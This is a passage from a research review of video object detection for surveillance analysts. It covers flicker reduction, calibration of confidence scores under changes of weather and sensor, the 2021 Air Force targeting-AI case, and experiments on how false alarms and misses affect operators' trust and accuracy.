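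A version of the rule that locked labels by confidence alone, without a vote, changed labels in 1.24% of observations. It was steadier than voting without locking but less accurate, at 63%. It often locked a wrong label after one confident mistake. The same tracking and locking software, together with its rules for filtering small detections, lowered the accuracy of a different detector from 73% to 67%. Much of this loss came from the filters, which relabelled small signs, and from the tracker, which withheld 7% of that detector's boxes.

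Locking a label doesn't help when the detector misses the object. *Albireo* handles this by drawing a box where the object should be, based on its recent movement. It does so only if the last real detection scored at least 0.5, and for no more than two missed frames in a row. Average precision was 0.617 with these predicted boxes and 0.572 to 0.578 in versions without them. In early trials, allowing five or eight missed frames lowered accuracy because boxes stayed on screen after they had stopped matching anything.

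*Albireo* saves energy by skipping the detector on some frames. The detector alone, running on every frame, scored 0.609, so most of the improvement from rescue made up for losses that the rest of the system had caused. The full system's boxes were also less exact, scoring 3.7 points below the detector alone under a stricter test of how well they fitted the objects.

*COVTrack++* recovers missed detections from boxes that the detector proposed in the current frame but scored too low to show, so it does not have to invent a position. If one of these boxes matches an object that had a high score in the previous frame, the software raises the box's score. It cannot help when the detector proposes no box.

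Simpler methods reduce jitter. Zhang and Wang averaged a detector's overlapping candidate boxes, weighted by score, instead of keeping only the best one. This improved both accuracy and stability with almost no extra computation. Averaging each box with the position predicted by a simple tracker made the boxes even steadier, with little effect on accuracy.

Trackers still have difficulty with longer gaps in detection. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, 2026) compared seven trackers on data from a robot moving among pedestrians. All seven received the same detections and had similar overall scores, between 24% and 30%. Yet when a person went undetected for one second, the best tracker kept the right identity in roughly the right place in 45% of cases, the next best in 37%, and the other five in fewer than 1%. These figures may not apply to video, because the robot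 used LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses.

After gaps of half a second, three of those five gave the returning person the same identity number in 60% to 79% of cases, though they showed a correct position throughout the gap in only about 0.2%. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados conclude that designers should separate the two functions, so that a tracker can stop displaying an uncertain position while keeping the person's identity number. An analyst would see the box disappear during the gap and come back with the same number.

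### The price of a steadier picture

Smoothing delays real changes along with false ones. Suppose a vehicle scores 0.95 until it drives out of view, when the score at that spot falls to 0.05. With a = 0.8, the smoothed score in the next frame is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. It then falls to 0.63, 0.51 and 0.42. With a threshold of 0.50, the box stays on for three frames after the vehicle has gone. This delay is 0.1 seconds at 30 frames per second and 0.6 seconds at 5.

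The same delay occurs when an object first appears. If the score at an empty spot jumps from 0.05 to 0.95, the smoothed score rises through 0.23, 0.37 and 0.49 before it reaches 0.58 and the box appears. A person who crosses a gap between two buildings in three frames would never get a box. Designers accept the delay because a false alarm that lasts three frames would also stay hidden.

Less smoothing brings the flicker back. With a = 0.25, the departed vehicle's score drops to 0.28 in one frame and its box vanishes at once. But the parked vehicle's box in the five-frame example would still blink four times, because the smoothed score would fall to just under 0.50 in the second frame and to 0.49 in the fourth. Simple hysteresis with thresholds of 0.50 and 0.40 keeps the parked vehicle's box steady and still removes the departed vehicle's box immediately. However, a hay bale that scores 0.51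 once keeps its box for as long as its score stays above 0.40.

Smoothing can also turn a blinking detection into a steady miss. Suppose the confidence score for a half-hidden truck alternates between 0.51 and 0.43. With a threshold of 0.50, its box appears in every second frame. With equal averaging, the running value drops below the threshold after the first frame and stays there, so the box disappears and an analyst who might have noticed it blinking no longer can.

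Label locking has similar drawbacks. In rain, the system in *Beyond Benchmarks* kept its earlier labels when the detector's confidence dropped. It found 73% of signs, about the same share as in dry conditions, but precision fell from 75% to 54%. The system also needs several observations before it can lock a label. At 71 kilometres an hour, the test car travelled about four metres between observations, so it passed some signs before the system could lock a label.

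A steady display may also hide how uncertain the detections were. After averaging, the parked vehicle's box looks the same as one around an object that scores 0.95 in every frame. Miller and colleagues' method keeps the counts from its 20 predictions, but a display that shows only the winning label leaves them out. When *Albireo* calculates accuracy, it gives each rescued box the score of the last real detection. If a display did the same, an analyst could see 0.90 beside a box in a frame where the detector had found nothing.

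Leaving flicker in would be a poor way to convey uncertainty. Some displays deliberately animate a mark to show doubt, but ordinary flicker also depends on lamps, compression and exposure, which have nothing to do with whether an object is, for example, a truck.

### Using instability as a warning

Software can monitor flicker even when the display hides it. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes short rules that check a detector's output for implausible patterns, such as a car that disappears for one frame and returns or an object that rapidly changes class. Across four applications, 88% to 100% of the cases the rules flagged were real errors. Some of these errors were among the outputs with the highest confidence scores, so a check for low scores would have missed them.

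These errors can also be used for training. If a car is present in the frames before and after a gap, software can fill in the missing box and use it as a training example. Kang and colleagues used such corrections to improve models by up to 46% in relative terms, without new human labelling. Paul and colleagues instead retrained the last part of a detector on 34,000 consecutive video frames. On their traffic video, the largest change in correct detections between successive frames fell from 42% to 33% of the objects present, and the number of identities fell from 157 to 94. That is still more than three for each of the 29 real tracks, but retraining adds no delay and leaves no old boxes on screen.

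A rule that looks for gaps cannot catch an object that the detector never finds. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried to catch such misses in LiDAR data from cars by monitoring activity inside the detector's neural network. Given one frame with a missed object and one without, their monitor gave the frame with the miss a higher error score 69% of the time using single frames and 70% using four in a row. Guessing would achieve 50%. A monitor based on the detector's highest confidence score achieved 44%, probably because frames with missed objects tend to be crowded and so contain more high-scoring detections.

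When Yatbaz and colleagues set their best monitor to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, it also raised an alarm on 76% of the frames without one. About 15% of the test frames contained a miss, so only about 18% of the alarms would have been correct. An operator would have to judge which alarms to trust as well as which detections.

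## Measurements of whether confidence scores are accurate

A detector learns from labeled images to score real objects high and everything else low, but this training does not ensure that detections scored 0.9 are right nine times out of ten. The network's last step converts its output to a number between 0 and 1, so the score looks like a probability even when it is not a reliable one. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) examined a network that judged whether images contained a vehicle and found its scores too close to 0 and 1. According to Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, the usual training mainly rewards choosing the right label, which tends to make networks overconfident.

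### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of this fault is expected calibration error. Researchers sort detections into groups by score, compare each group's average score with the share of its detections that are correct, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |precisionₘ − scoreₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of detections in group m and N is the total. Suppose a tool draws 100 boxes.

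| Average score | Boxes | Correct | Precision | Gap | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The expected calibration error is 0.13, but an operator who acts mainly on the highest scores faces a larger gap of 0.20 between confidence and accuracy. A low error also doesn't guarantee that the scores are useful. If the tool gave all 100 boxes a score of 0.63, the error would be zero, because 63 are correct, but the scores would not help anyone choose between the boxes.

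The result also depends on which boxes the researcher counts. Suppose the detector proposed another 900 boxes with an average score of 0.02, and 18 of them were correct. Including them would cut the error from 0.13 to 0.013, although the operator never sees them. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues) criticises the common practice of counting only boxes that score above 0.30. One detector ranked worst at that threshold but had the lowest error of the group at 0.70. An agency comparing tools should therefore measure calibration at the threshold its operators will use.

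### Misplaced boxes and missed objects

A detector can label an object correctly but misplace its box, and Kuzucu and colleagues describe two measures that treat this error differently. One compares the confidence score with precision alone. The other, location-aware calibration error, compares it with precision multiplied by the average overlap between correct boxes and true ones. Suppose detections with a score of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time, and the correct boxes have an average overlap of 0.75. The first measure gives no error, while the second gives a gap of 0.20, the difference between 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60.

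The overlap rule works badly for very small objects. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied infrared drone images in which the smallest people fill boxes of about 4 by 12 pixels. If the tool places a box of that size two pixels too far to one side and one pixel too high, the overlap is only 0.30, so the box counts as wrong under the usual threshold of 0.5. The same shift on a box of 32 by 96 pixels leaves an overlap of about 0.87. Zhang and Su also judged boxes by a measure of distance. Of the detections that failed the overlap test and had no other person nearby, 84% were correct by this measure.

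The overlap rule affects training as well as testing. When Zhang and Su trained a detector to match its scores to the rule, its location-aware error rose from 0.069 to 0.076 for people who stood out least from the background. The training had lowered the scores of boxes that were on target. An analyst looking for people would probably accept a box two pixels off and find those scores too low.

Missed objects have no score, so they don't count towards calibration error. Riedlinger and colleagues point out that ordinary detectors give no probability that an area without boxes is really empty. Their model estimates the expected number of objects in any region of the image, and calculates the probability that the region is empty as e^(−expected number). An estimate of 0.05 objects on a stretch of road gives a 95% probability that it is empty, and an estimate of 0.5 gives 61%. These probabilities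 were well calibrated in tests that included street scenes and drone images. An analyst could use them to decide which unmarked footage to skip.

### Rescaling scores

The correction that takes the least work is to adjust the detector's scores without changing the detector. Developers run the detector on labeled images that they kept out of training, measure how often detections with each score were correct, and fit a rule that converts raw scores into corrected ones. For the 100 boxes above, such a rule would change a score of 0.90 to about 0.70.

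Temperature scaling uses a single number, T. It converts each score s to ln(s/(1 − s)), divides by T and converts the result back. With T = 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.60 becomes 0.55. Platt scaling adds a second number that shifts all the scores up or down. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps, with the one condition that a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected score. None of these methods can put a true detection above a false one that had a higher raw score, because they use only the score.

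Kuzucu and colleagues tested isotonic regression on a detector for everyday photographs. It cut calibration error from 0.128 to 0.013, while a competing method that builds calibration into training had an error of 0.087. The regression achieved 0.013 when it was fitted to photographs from the same collection as the test photographs. When it was fitted to another collection, the error was 0.142, which is worse than with no correction.

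### Ensembles and repeated sampling

An ensemble is a set of separately trained detectors that run on the same image. The software groups boxes that seem to mark the same object and combines their scores. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) describes combining the scores so that a box supported by only a few detectors cannot get a high score. For example, if three of five detectors give a box 0.9 and the other two draw nothing, counting the missing boxes as zeros gives an average of 0.54.

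Bayesian sampling gets several answers from one network. Miller and colleagues' anti-flicker software did this by drawing new weights for each prediction. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this more simply by switching off a random part of the network on each run. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues, 2025) used it to flag doubtful classifications of landmines and unexploded shells, though only on simulated data.

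Disagreement between runs can help separate two sources of doubt. *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection* (2025) illustrates them with camouflaged animals. An animal that blends into the branches produces aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the image itself. A kind of camouflage that was missing from the training data produces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the network has learned. If all five members of an ensemble give a dark shape a score of 0.5, the image is probably ambiguous. If some give it 0.95 and others 0.05, the average may still be about 0.5, but the disagreement suggests that the shape is unlike the training data. An analyst might ask for a closer look at an ambiguous image, but disregard the tool's score when the ensemble disagrees. This test can fail because detectors trained on the same images may all make the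 same mistake with high confidence.

Evidential learning tries to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in a single run. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites criticism that these methods underestimate the uncertainty from unfamiliar data and depend heavily on one training setting.

Sampling does not always improve detectors' confidence scores. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Query2Uncertainty* on software that locates road users in three dimensions from several cameras. Calibration error rose from 0.086 with the original scores to 0.091 with an ensemble of six and 0.095 with six runs of Monte Carlo dropout. Both methods also lowered accuracy, because the software that grouped the boxes merged objects standing close together. Isotonic regression, fitted separately for each kind of object, reduced the error to 0.030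 with almost no extra computation.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or a list that contains the truth at a chosen rate. Suppose developers want the list to include the correct label at least 90% of the time, and they have 99 labeled objects for calibration. For each object, they subtract the correct label's score from 1, so the result is large when the detector gave that label a low score. They sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. If it is 0.8, the tool lists every label that scores at least 0.2. A shape that scores 0.55 for "truck", 0.30 for "car" and 0.15 for "bus" gets the list "truck or car".

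*Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) states the guarantee in its general form:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Y is the true answer, C(X) is the list or range for input X, and α is the error rate the developers accept, here 10%. The guarantee holds even if the detector is poor, but a poor detector produces long lists. The guarantee requires the calibration data and the new case to be exchangeable, which means shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. Calibrating on summer footage and then flying in winter breaks this condition.

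The guarantee also applies only on average. If 90% of the objects are cars and the list is right for 95% of them, it can be right for just 45% of trucks and still reach 90% overall. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrates each class separately to address this. It also puts margins around boxes, allowing each side a 2.5% chance of error to be 90% sure of containing all four sides. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, cite a test that compared conformal ranges for boxes with an ensemble's. With a target of 90%, the conformal ranges contained the true box 88% of the time and the ensemble's ranges 21%.

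Adding a margin around each box does not help with objects that have no box, so Taylor and colleagues apply a related method to the threshold. They choose the highest threshold at which the average share of objects missed in the calibration images, with a small correction for the number of images, is at most 20%. This keeps the expected share of missed objects at or below 20% on new images from the same conditions.

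On one collection of bad-weather traffic images, a single threshold for all weather missed 25% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept misses at about 19% in each, with between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image. In a second collection, a threshold set on clear-day images missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Setting the threshold on night images brought misses back to the 20% limit, but produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. An analyst could hardly use an image with 117 false boxes, so the guarantee on misses has little practical value at night.

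Taylor and colleagues instead propose basing the cutoff on how bad each kind of error is. If a user would accept λ false alarms to avoid one miss, the tool should show any box whose probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ), or about 9% when λ = 10. This rule resembles the ideal operator's cutoff in signal detection theory, and it works only if the probability is calibrated.

### Changes of weather, place and sensor

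All these corrections rely on past data. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors used outside the setting they were trained in, concludes that their calibration often fails. Scores may become too high or too low, and the error can differ between classes, object sizes and parts of the image.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime driving scenes. They then measured calibration error on similar scenes and on a second collection of images taken in bad weather or at night. The table gives the results for three of the detectors.

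| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

Faster R-CNN and DETR were overconfident or underconfident by a wide margin even in clear weather, and were worse in every other condition. YOLOv8m seems to have become better calibrated at night, but its average precision fell by 53% and it found only 12% of the buses, compared with 55% on clear days. The buses it missed had no scores, so they could not raise its calibration error. Its low calibration errors may also be partly due to large numbers of boxes with scores near zero, as in the example with 900 extra boxes.

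DETR's figures may reflect its training as much as its design. Mahin and colleagues trained all five detectors for the same number of rounds, and DETR was by far the least accurate even in clear weather. Kuzucu and colleagues cut the calibration error of a related detector from 0.138 to 0.029 by training it for longer on larger images.

Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted rescaling rules on ordinary driving data, then applied them to data with ten kinds of simulated corruption. With the camera system, the error of the raw scores rose from 0.086 to 0.130, and the error after correction by isotonic regression rose from 0.030 to 0.074. With a LiDAR system, the raw error rose from 0.155 to 0.225 and the corrected error from 0.019 to 0.071. The correction lost much of its accuracy but still gave lower error than the raw scores, unlike the mismatched rule in Kuzucu and colleagues' test.

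A change of city had a smaller effect. A camera system trained and corrected on scenes from Boston had an error of 0.051 in Singapore, compared with 0.101 without the correction. Beemelmanns and colleagues reduced this to 0.036 by also adjusting each detection's score according to how closely the detection resembled correct ones in the training data. Under simulated corruption, the same addition reduced the camera system's error only from 0.074 to 0.072.

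For terrain, the closest evidence concerns accuracy rather than calibration. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 versions of detectors on low-altitude images of surface landmines. The best average precision was 0.908 on images from Italy, where the ground was like that in the training images, and 0.799 on images from the United States. A different detector scored highest in each country, and the one that did best on the American images found 67.5% of the mines.

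Lekhak and colleagues also found that the labels for the two mine types were swapped in the American images in the earlier version of this collection. Correcting the swap raised the average precision of one family of detectors by about 25 points. The swap would also have distorted a calibration test, which would have counted correct predictions as wrong.

A change of input can also affect accuracy and calibration differently. Zhang and colleagues gave a model that detects people in infrared images the measured temperature difference between each person and the surroundings. Its average precision was 0.022 higher than with an imitation of that measurement computed from image brightness. But its calibration error was 0.142, compared with about 0.05 when they removed the absolute temperature scale or paired the readings with the wrong images.

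### The Air Force test made public in 2021

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer on the US Air Force staff. Later writers often shorten the case, which comes from this article. Simpson probably made the remarks on 6 December 2021, when the general was on stage at a military intelligence conference, according to a photograph caption by Scrinopskie (2021) in *Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, USAF Delivers Remarks*.

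The Air Force tested an experimental target-recognition program, which performed well when the sensor viewed the ground at a slant and there was one surface-to-surface missile to find. The testers then had the program look for several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was "accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time" on this data, and added, "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

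The 90% was therefore the program's own confidence, not an accuracy measured before the change. It could mean that the program gave its detections an average score of 0.9, or that it gave high confidence scores in nine cases out of ten. Defense One does not report the number of images or specify whether the 25% refers to precision, recall or correct labels. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test in which the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles had all changed.

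If the average score was 0.9 and the precision was 25%, the gap was 0.65, larger than any in Mahin and colleagues' results. Simpson blamed the training data, but three things changed at once, so this case doesn't show which one caused the gap. A rough spoken figure from one test is also weak evidence of how large such gaps usually are. The figure does fit the more careful measurements, in which scores often stayed too high after conditions changed.

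### Confidence in a whole event

Analysts often want to find events, such as a vehicle stopping beside a building, rather than single objects. Software that finds events has to detect the objects, follow them from frame to frame and decide whether their movements match a pattern. It can go wrong at each step. If each of the three steps is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are right 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. Multiplying the figures can give the wrong answer when the errors are related, as they usually are. For example, haze that hides a vehicle from the detector also makes it harder to follow.

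Neumann, Knegjens and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the uncertainty of event detection in full motion video*, judged the final result instead of multiplying separate probabilities for each step. They trained a second program, a classifier, on events that the detection program had reported, some correct and some not. The classifier used measurements of the raw video, such as image quality, and characteristics of the detections to learn which combinations tended to go with mistakes. It could therefore account for errors from every step.

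Neumann and colleagues tested the method on two sets of video from aircraft, one similar to the training material and one of a different type. They concluded that the classifier's output could provide a confidence score for each event and rank events by reliability, though the method needed further work to be robust. Scores can rank events correctly without being calibrated. Even if events with a score of 0.8 were real only 60% of the time, an analyst short of time could benefit from starting with the highest-scoring events, as long as events with a score of 0.5 were real less often.

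## Experiments on detection errors and inconsistency

Smoothing a detector's output makes it steadier but somewhat slower or less accurate. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on which faults reduce operators' trust and which cause them to make mistakes. Researchers have tested the effects of false alarms and misses on many participants, but there is much less evidence about flicker.

### Misplaced, false and missing boxes

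*Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?* (de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert, 2024) directly compared box errors by asking online workers to count fish and other aquatic animals in photographs. About 36 people took part in each of seven versions of the task, all based on the same 30 photographs. The researchers added errors of a chosen kind and size to correct boxes rather than using a real detector.

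One version shifted every box until its overlap with the true box was only half of the area the two covered together, equivalent to sliding it sideways by a third of its width. Another doubled the number of boxes by adding false ones at random, which cut precision to 50%. A third removed half of the boxes, which cut recall to 50%. Two more versions used small dots instead of boxes. Participants who saw marks then answered 12 questions about the system, which gave a trust score out of 100.

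| What participants saw | Average counting error | Seconds per image | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 3.7 | 18.6 | – |
| Accurate boxes | 1.5 | 17.0 | 63.7 |
| Shifted boxes | 1.3 | 29.7 | 62.5 |
| Accurate dots | 0.7 | 15.8 | 57.7 |
| Shifted dots | 1.5 | 18.5 | 63.7 |
| Accurate boxes and as many false ones | 2.5 | 21.9 | 28.8 |
| Half of the boxes missing | 2.2 | 17.9 | 23.9 |

Shifting the boxes had no detectable effect on trust or on the accuracy of the counts, though it added more than 12 seconds per image. False and missing boxes cut trust by more than half. People with these boxes still counted more accurately than people with no boxes, so the low trust scores reflected the tool's visible errors more than its usefulness. The dots halved the counting error without raising trust.

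de Witte and colleagues suggest that people judged the system by how well they thought they had done themselves. The task may also explain part of the result. Someone counting fish can count the boxes and ignore exactly where they are, so a shifted box does little harm and a missing one gives a wrong answer. Shifted boxes might cost more trust in a job that depends on position, such as judging how close a vehicle is to a house.

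A missing box in a photograph resembles one frame of a blinking detection, and a shifted box resembles one frame of jitter. The experiment therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that blinking reduces trust more than jitter does. The pictures were still, so participants never saw a box move or vanish. Losing half of all boxes is also a much worse fault than losing one box for a few frames, and someone watching a video knows from earlier frames that the tool had found the object. Movement draws the eye, so a shaking box may annoy people more than one that is slightly off target. The participants were also not analysts, and nothing important depended on their counts.

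### Inconsistent output on similar frames

*IKIWISI* (Islam, Reza and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing flicker. It studied vision-language models, which can look for any object a user names. Its software shows a model's output for a video as a grid, with a row for each object and a column for each selected frame. A cell is green if the model reports the object in that frame and red if it does not. Fifteen participants, seven of them AI specialists, used the grid to rate five models on five video segments each.

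Five of the 15 participants objected strongly when a model gave different answers for nearly identical frames, and they marked it down heavily. One said that such a model either "has not learned anything or makes random predictions". This finding comes from participants' comments, and Islam and colleagues did not measure how much the inconsistency lowered the ratings. The participants saw coloured cells rather than boxes flickering over video.

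The most inconsistent model was also the least accurate, so the effects of inconsistency and inaccuracy on trust are hard to separate. The model labelled each cell by coin flip, producing a checkerboard-like pattern that almost always lowered participants' trust. There is a hint that the pattern affected trust independently of accuracy. The model's accuracy varied by chance between segments, but this accounted for only 4% of the variation in its ratings, compared with 83% for the other models.

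Steady output had the opposite effect. Participants formed a good impression of a single-colour row before checking it, and often looked at only the first one or two cells. Some ignored an odd cell in an otherwise uniform row. Operators could similarly accept a false detection because it is steady, such as a "vehicle" box that stays on a hay bale for a full minute.

A change in output did not always reduce trust. When a single cell differed from its neighbours, participants usually checked the frame to see why, and their confidence rose sharply if the model turned out to be right. An analyst who checks why a box vanished and finds that the vehicle has just driven behind a barn may also trust the tool more. Participants' tolerance for errors also depended on the task. One participant would accept a mistake or two in a tool that describes videos, because the neighbouring frames fill in the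 gap, but not in one that guides blind people across a road.

We found no experiment that varied flicker alone and measured its effect on trust, though one may exist. Such an experiment would have to hold precision and recall constant. For example, one group could watch the truck detector from the earlier comparison that loses the truck halfway through the video, while another group watches the one that finds it in every second frame. Any difference in trust would then come from the timing of the misses, not their number.

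Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023), in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, studied professional annotators who correct boxes around faces in video so that software can blur the faces. Screen recordings from two pilot sessions with ten annotators each showed that the annotators spent most of their time on a small share of the boxes: tiny boxes, duplicates and detections that lasted only a few frames.

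Xu and colleagues responded by having one of their tools delete any track shorter than ten frames, although some of these tracks were real faces. Annotators were much faster at drawing a missing face from scratch than at filling the gaps in a broken track, so a face the tool missed entirely was less trouble for them than a flickering detection. An analyst who only needs to notice a vehicle might prefer a flickering detection to none, because it at least draws attention to the right place.

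### Flagging more or flagging less

The main experiment by Xu and colleagues compared a tool that flagged too much with one that flagged too little. They divided 78 professional annotators into three groups of 26, and each annotator worked through 24 videos of 30 seconds each. One group drew boxes by hand, with only a standard feature that fills in the frames between two hand-drawn boxes. The second corrected the output of a "restrained" tool, which showed only faces the detector scored at 0.8 or higher. The third corrected the output of a "zealous" tool, which started with detections scored as low as 0.01 and then filtered out duplicates and short tracks.

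Before anyone corrected the tools' output, the restrained tool was more accurate, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 93.4%, compared with 90.9% for the zealous tool. But annotators worked faster with the zealous tool, averaging 0.73 hours per video, compared with 0.91 hours with the restrained tool and 1.05 hours by hand. The finished work was about equally good with either tool, at 96.9% and 96.8%, and better than the 94.5% achieved by hand. Annotators also missed fewer faces with the zealous tool, which mattered most because a single unblurred frame can reveal who someone is.

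The groups differed in speed because false tracks are quicker to correct than missing faces. An annotator can delete a false track of any length with two clicks, but has to draw a missing face and adjust it over many frames. In easy videos, with about one face on screen, the three groups took about the same time.

Xu and colleagues then had everyone annotate another 12 videos by hand. People who had spent two to three weeks with the restrained tool were now slower than both other groups, mainly because the less experienced among them struggled with crowded videos. Former users of the restrained tool also found a smaller share of the faces than former users of the zealous tool, a gap that came mostly from experienced workers. Former users of the zealous tool were as fast as people who had worked by hand throughout.

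Xu and colleagues suggest that people may have come to see the restrained tool's omissions as an acceptable standard, or may have learned awkward ways of working from its tracker, which was designed for software that runs without human help. Because the two tools used different trackers, the experiment can't separate these explanations, and some of the time saved with the zealous tool may have come from its cleaner tracks rather than its extra boxes.

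Xu and colleagues asked people what they thought of the tools but report no trust scores. After the first stage, both groups with a tool said it had made the work easier. After the second, they preferred working by hand in several respects, although the tools had made them faster and more accurate. The researchers suspect that people favoured whichever method they had used last.

False alarms did far more harm than missed targets in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018). In this experiment, 140 students and online workers clicked on tanks in simulated grassland scenes, with icons above the tanks like those an augmented-reality headset might show. The system left some tanks unmarked for one group, while for the other it marked every tank but also put tank icons above some houses. Participants worked with six systems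 whose reliability ranged from 25% to 100%.

People in the false-alarm group were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as the other group, even though every tank they missed had an icon above it. They were also twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. As the number of false icons grew, they spent less time on each scene and accepted more of them, though in theory they should have become more sceptical. Monfort and colleagues think the clutter overwhelmed them and they partly gave up. The group with unmarked tanks searched for longer as the system got worse, and found the work more draining, but performed no worse than without any icons.

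The two groups nevertheless gave similar trust ratings at each level of reliability, so a trust survey would not have revealed the large difference in their performance. In the fish experiment, trust fell sharply even though the faulty boxes still helped. In both experiments, trust ratings were a poor guide to whether the tool helped.

The design probably exaggerates the harm from false alarms. At 25% reliability, the false-alarm group's scenes contained 9 tanks and 27 marked houses, while the other group's scenes contained 36 tanks, 27 of them unmarked. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so some of the false-alarm group's extra misses may have occurred because its scenes had fewer tanks.

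Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, ran a series of experiments in which false alarms did less damage than misses. The team was interested in nuclear safeguards, where inspectors may use software to look for features such as cooling towers in images (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2020, *Deep Learning Models are Only As Good as Their Users*). In a more abstract test, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024, *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*) showed online workers pictures of ten letters on a cloudy background. Participants had to decide whether one letter was a perfect T or all had off-centre crossbars. A simulated detector put a blue box around any letter it identified as a perfect T.

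In one of these experiments, with 587 participants, the detector was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of the images. Participants answered correctly on 91% to 93% of images when all of the detector's errors were false alarms, and on 83% to 92% when all of them were misses. They overruled 64% to 78% of the false alarms but found only 37% to 48% of the Ts that the detector had missed.

These experiments suggest that the balance depends on how much effort it takes to dismiss a false mark compared with finding an unmarked object. A participant in the Sandia test could dismiss a box by looking at one letter, and an annotator could do it with two clicks. The people looking for tanks had to check several icons at once, some above small, distant houses. An analyst who can zoom in on a box and reject it in a second can probably work well with a tool that flags a lot. But if the same setting puts dozens of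 boxes over a crowded town, the analyst could be worse at finding vehicles than without the tool.

The annotators also had to check every frame, so they would look at unmarked footage whatever the tool did. An analyst with more video than anyone can watch may skip footage without boxes, in which case nobody would see the objects the tool missed.

False alarms may keep people alert. With the detector that was right 90% of the time, participants overruled 89% of false alarms when two thirds of its errors were false alarms, but only 50% when one third were. These percentages are rough because each person saw just four to eight false alarms. Participants also seemed to find more of the Ts the detector missed when false alarms were common, but that difference was not statistically significant.

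Matzen and colleagues also tested whether changing the instructions would help people find targets the detector had missed. They told some participants that the most important thing was to correctly classify images without a T. These people spent longer on images without boxes and found 36% to 51% of the missed Ts, compared with 20% to 30% among people told that all images mattered equally. Warning participants that the detector might miss targets and asking them to look out for this made no detectable difference. An instruction to verify that unmarked footage is empty might therefore help an analyst more than a reminder that the tool makes mistakes.

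### How reliable a tool must be

The Sandia experiments suggest that a detector can help operators even when its reliability is well below 70%. Designers of automated aids often cite about 70% as the minimum, below which an operator would do better without the aid. In a version with 208 participants, the detector was right on 50% to 95% of the images. Participants' accuracy rose from 87% with the worst detector to 97% with the best, while people in a separate experiment without a detector scored 80%.

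Only 32 of the worst detector's 72 boxes contained a T. People could still benefit from this detector because a correct box saved them a search and they could reject a wrong one in a moment. In the fish photographs, boxes with a precision or recall of 50% also led to better counts than no boxes.

However, the Sandia comparison overstates how much the weak detectors helped, because the people who worked without one were ordinary online workers, while the 208 who had one held a qualification that the recruitment website gives to its most dependable workers. The later experiments allow a fairer comparison because they used only ordinary workers. With a detector that was right 70% of the time, these workers were between 82% and 87% accurate in ten of the 12 conditions, 80% in one and 91% in the other. They therefore usually gained a few percentage points over working alone, compared with the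 apparent gain of 11 points among the better-qualified workers. Matzen and colleagues did not give ordinary workers a detector that was right less than 70% of the time, so it is unclear whether one that is right half of the time would help them.

More reliable detectors made people less likely to catch the errors that remained. The table gives results for the better-qualified group.

| Images the detector got right | Participants' overall accuracy | False alarms they overruled | Missed Ts they found |
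|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 93% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 96% | 89% | 52% |

People working without a detector found 74% of the Ts, so participants with a detector were less likely to find a T it missed than if they had worked without one. The more reliable detector was still the better choice. At 70% reliability, the detector missed the T in 12 of each participant's images, and the participant overlooked about four of those Ts. At 90%, it missed only four, and the participant overlooked about two. But an operator who has often seen the tool succeed has less reason to look where it found nothing, and in surveillance an object it missed may be the one that matters.

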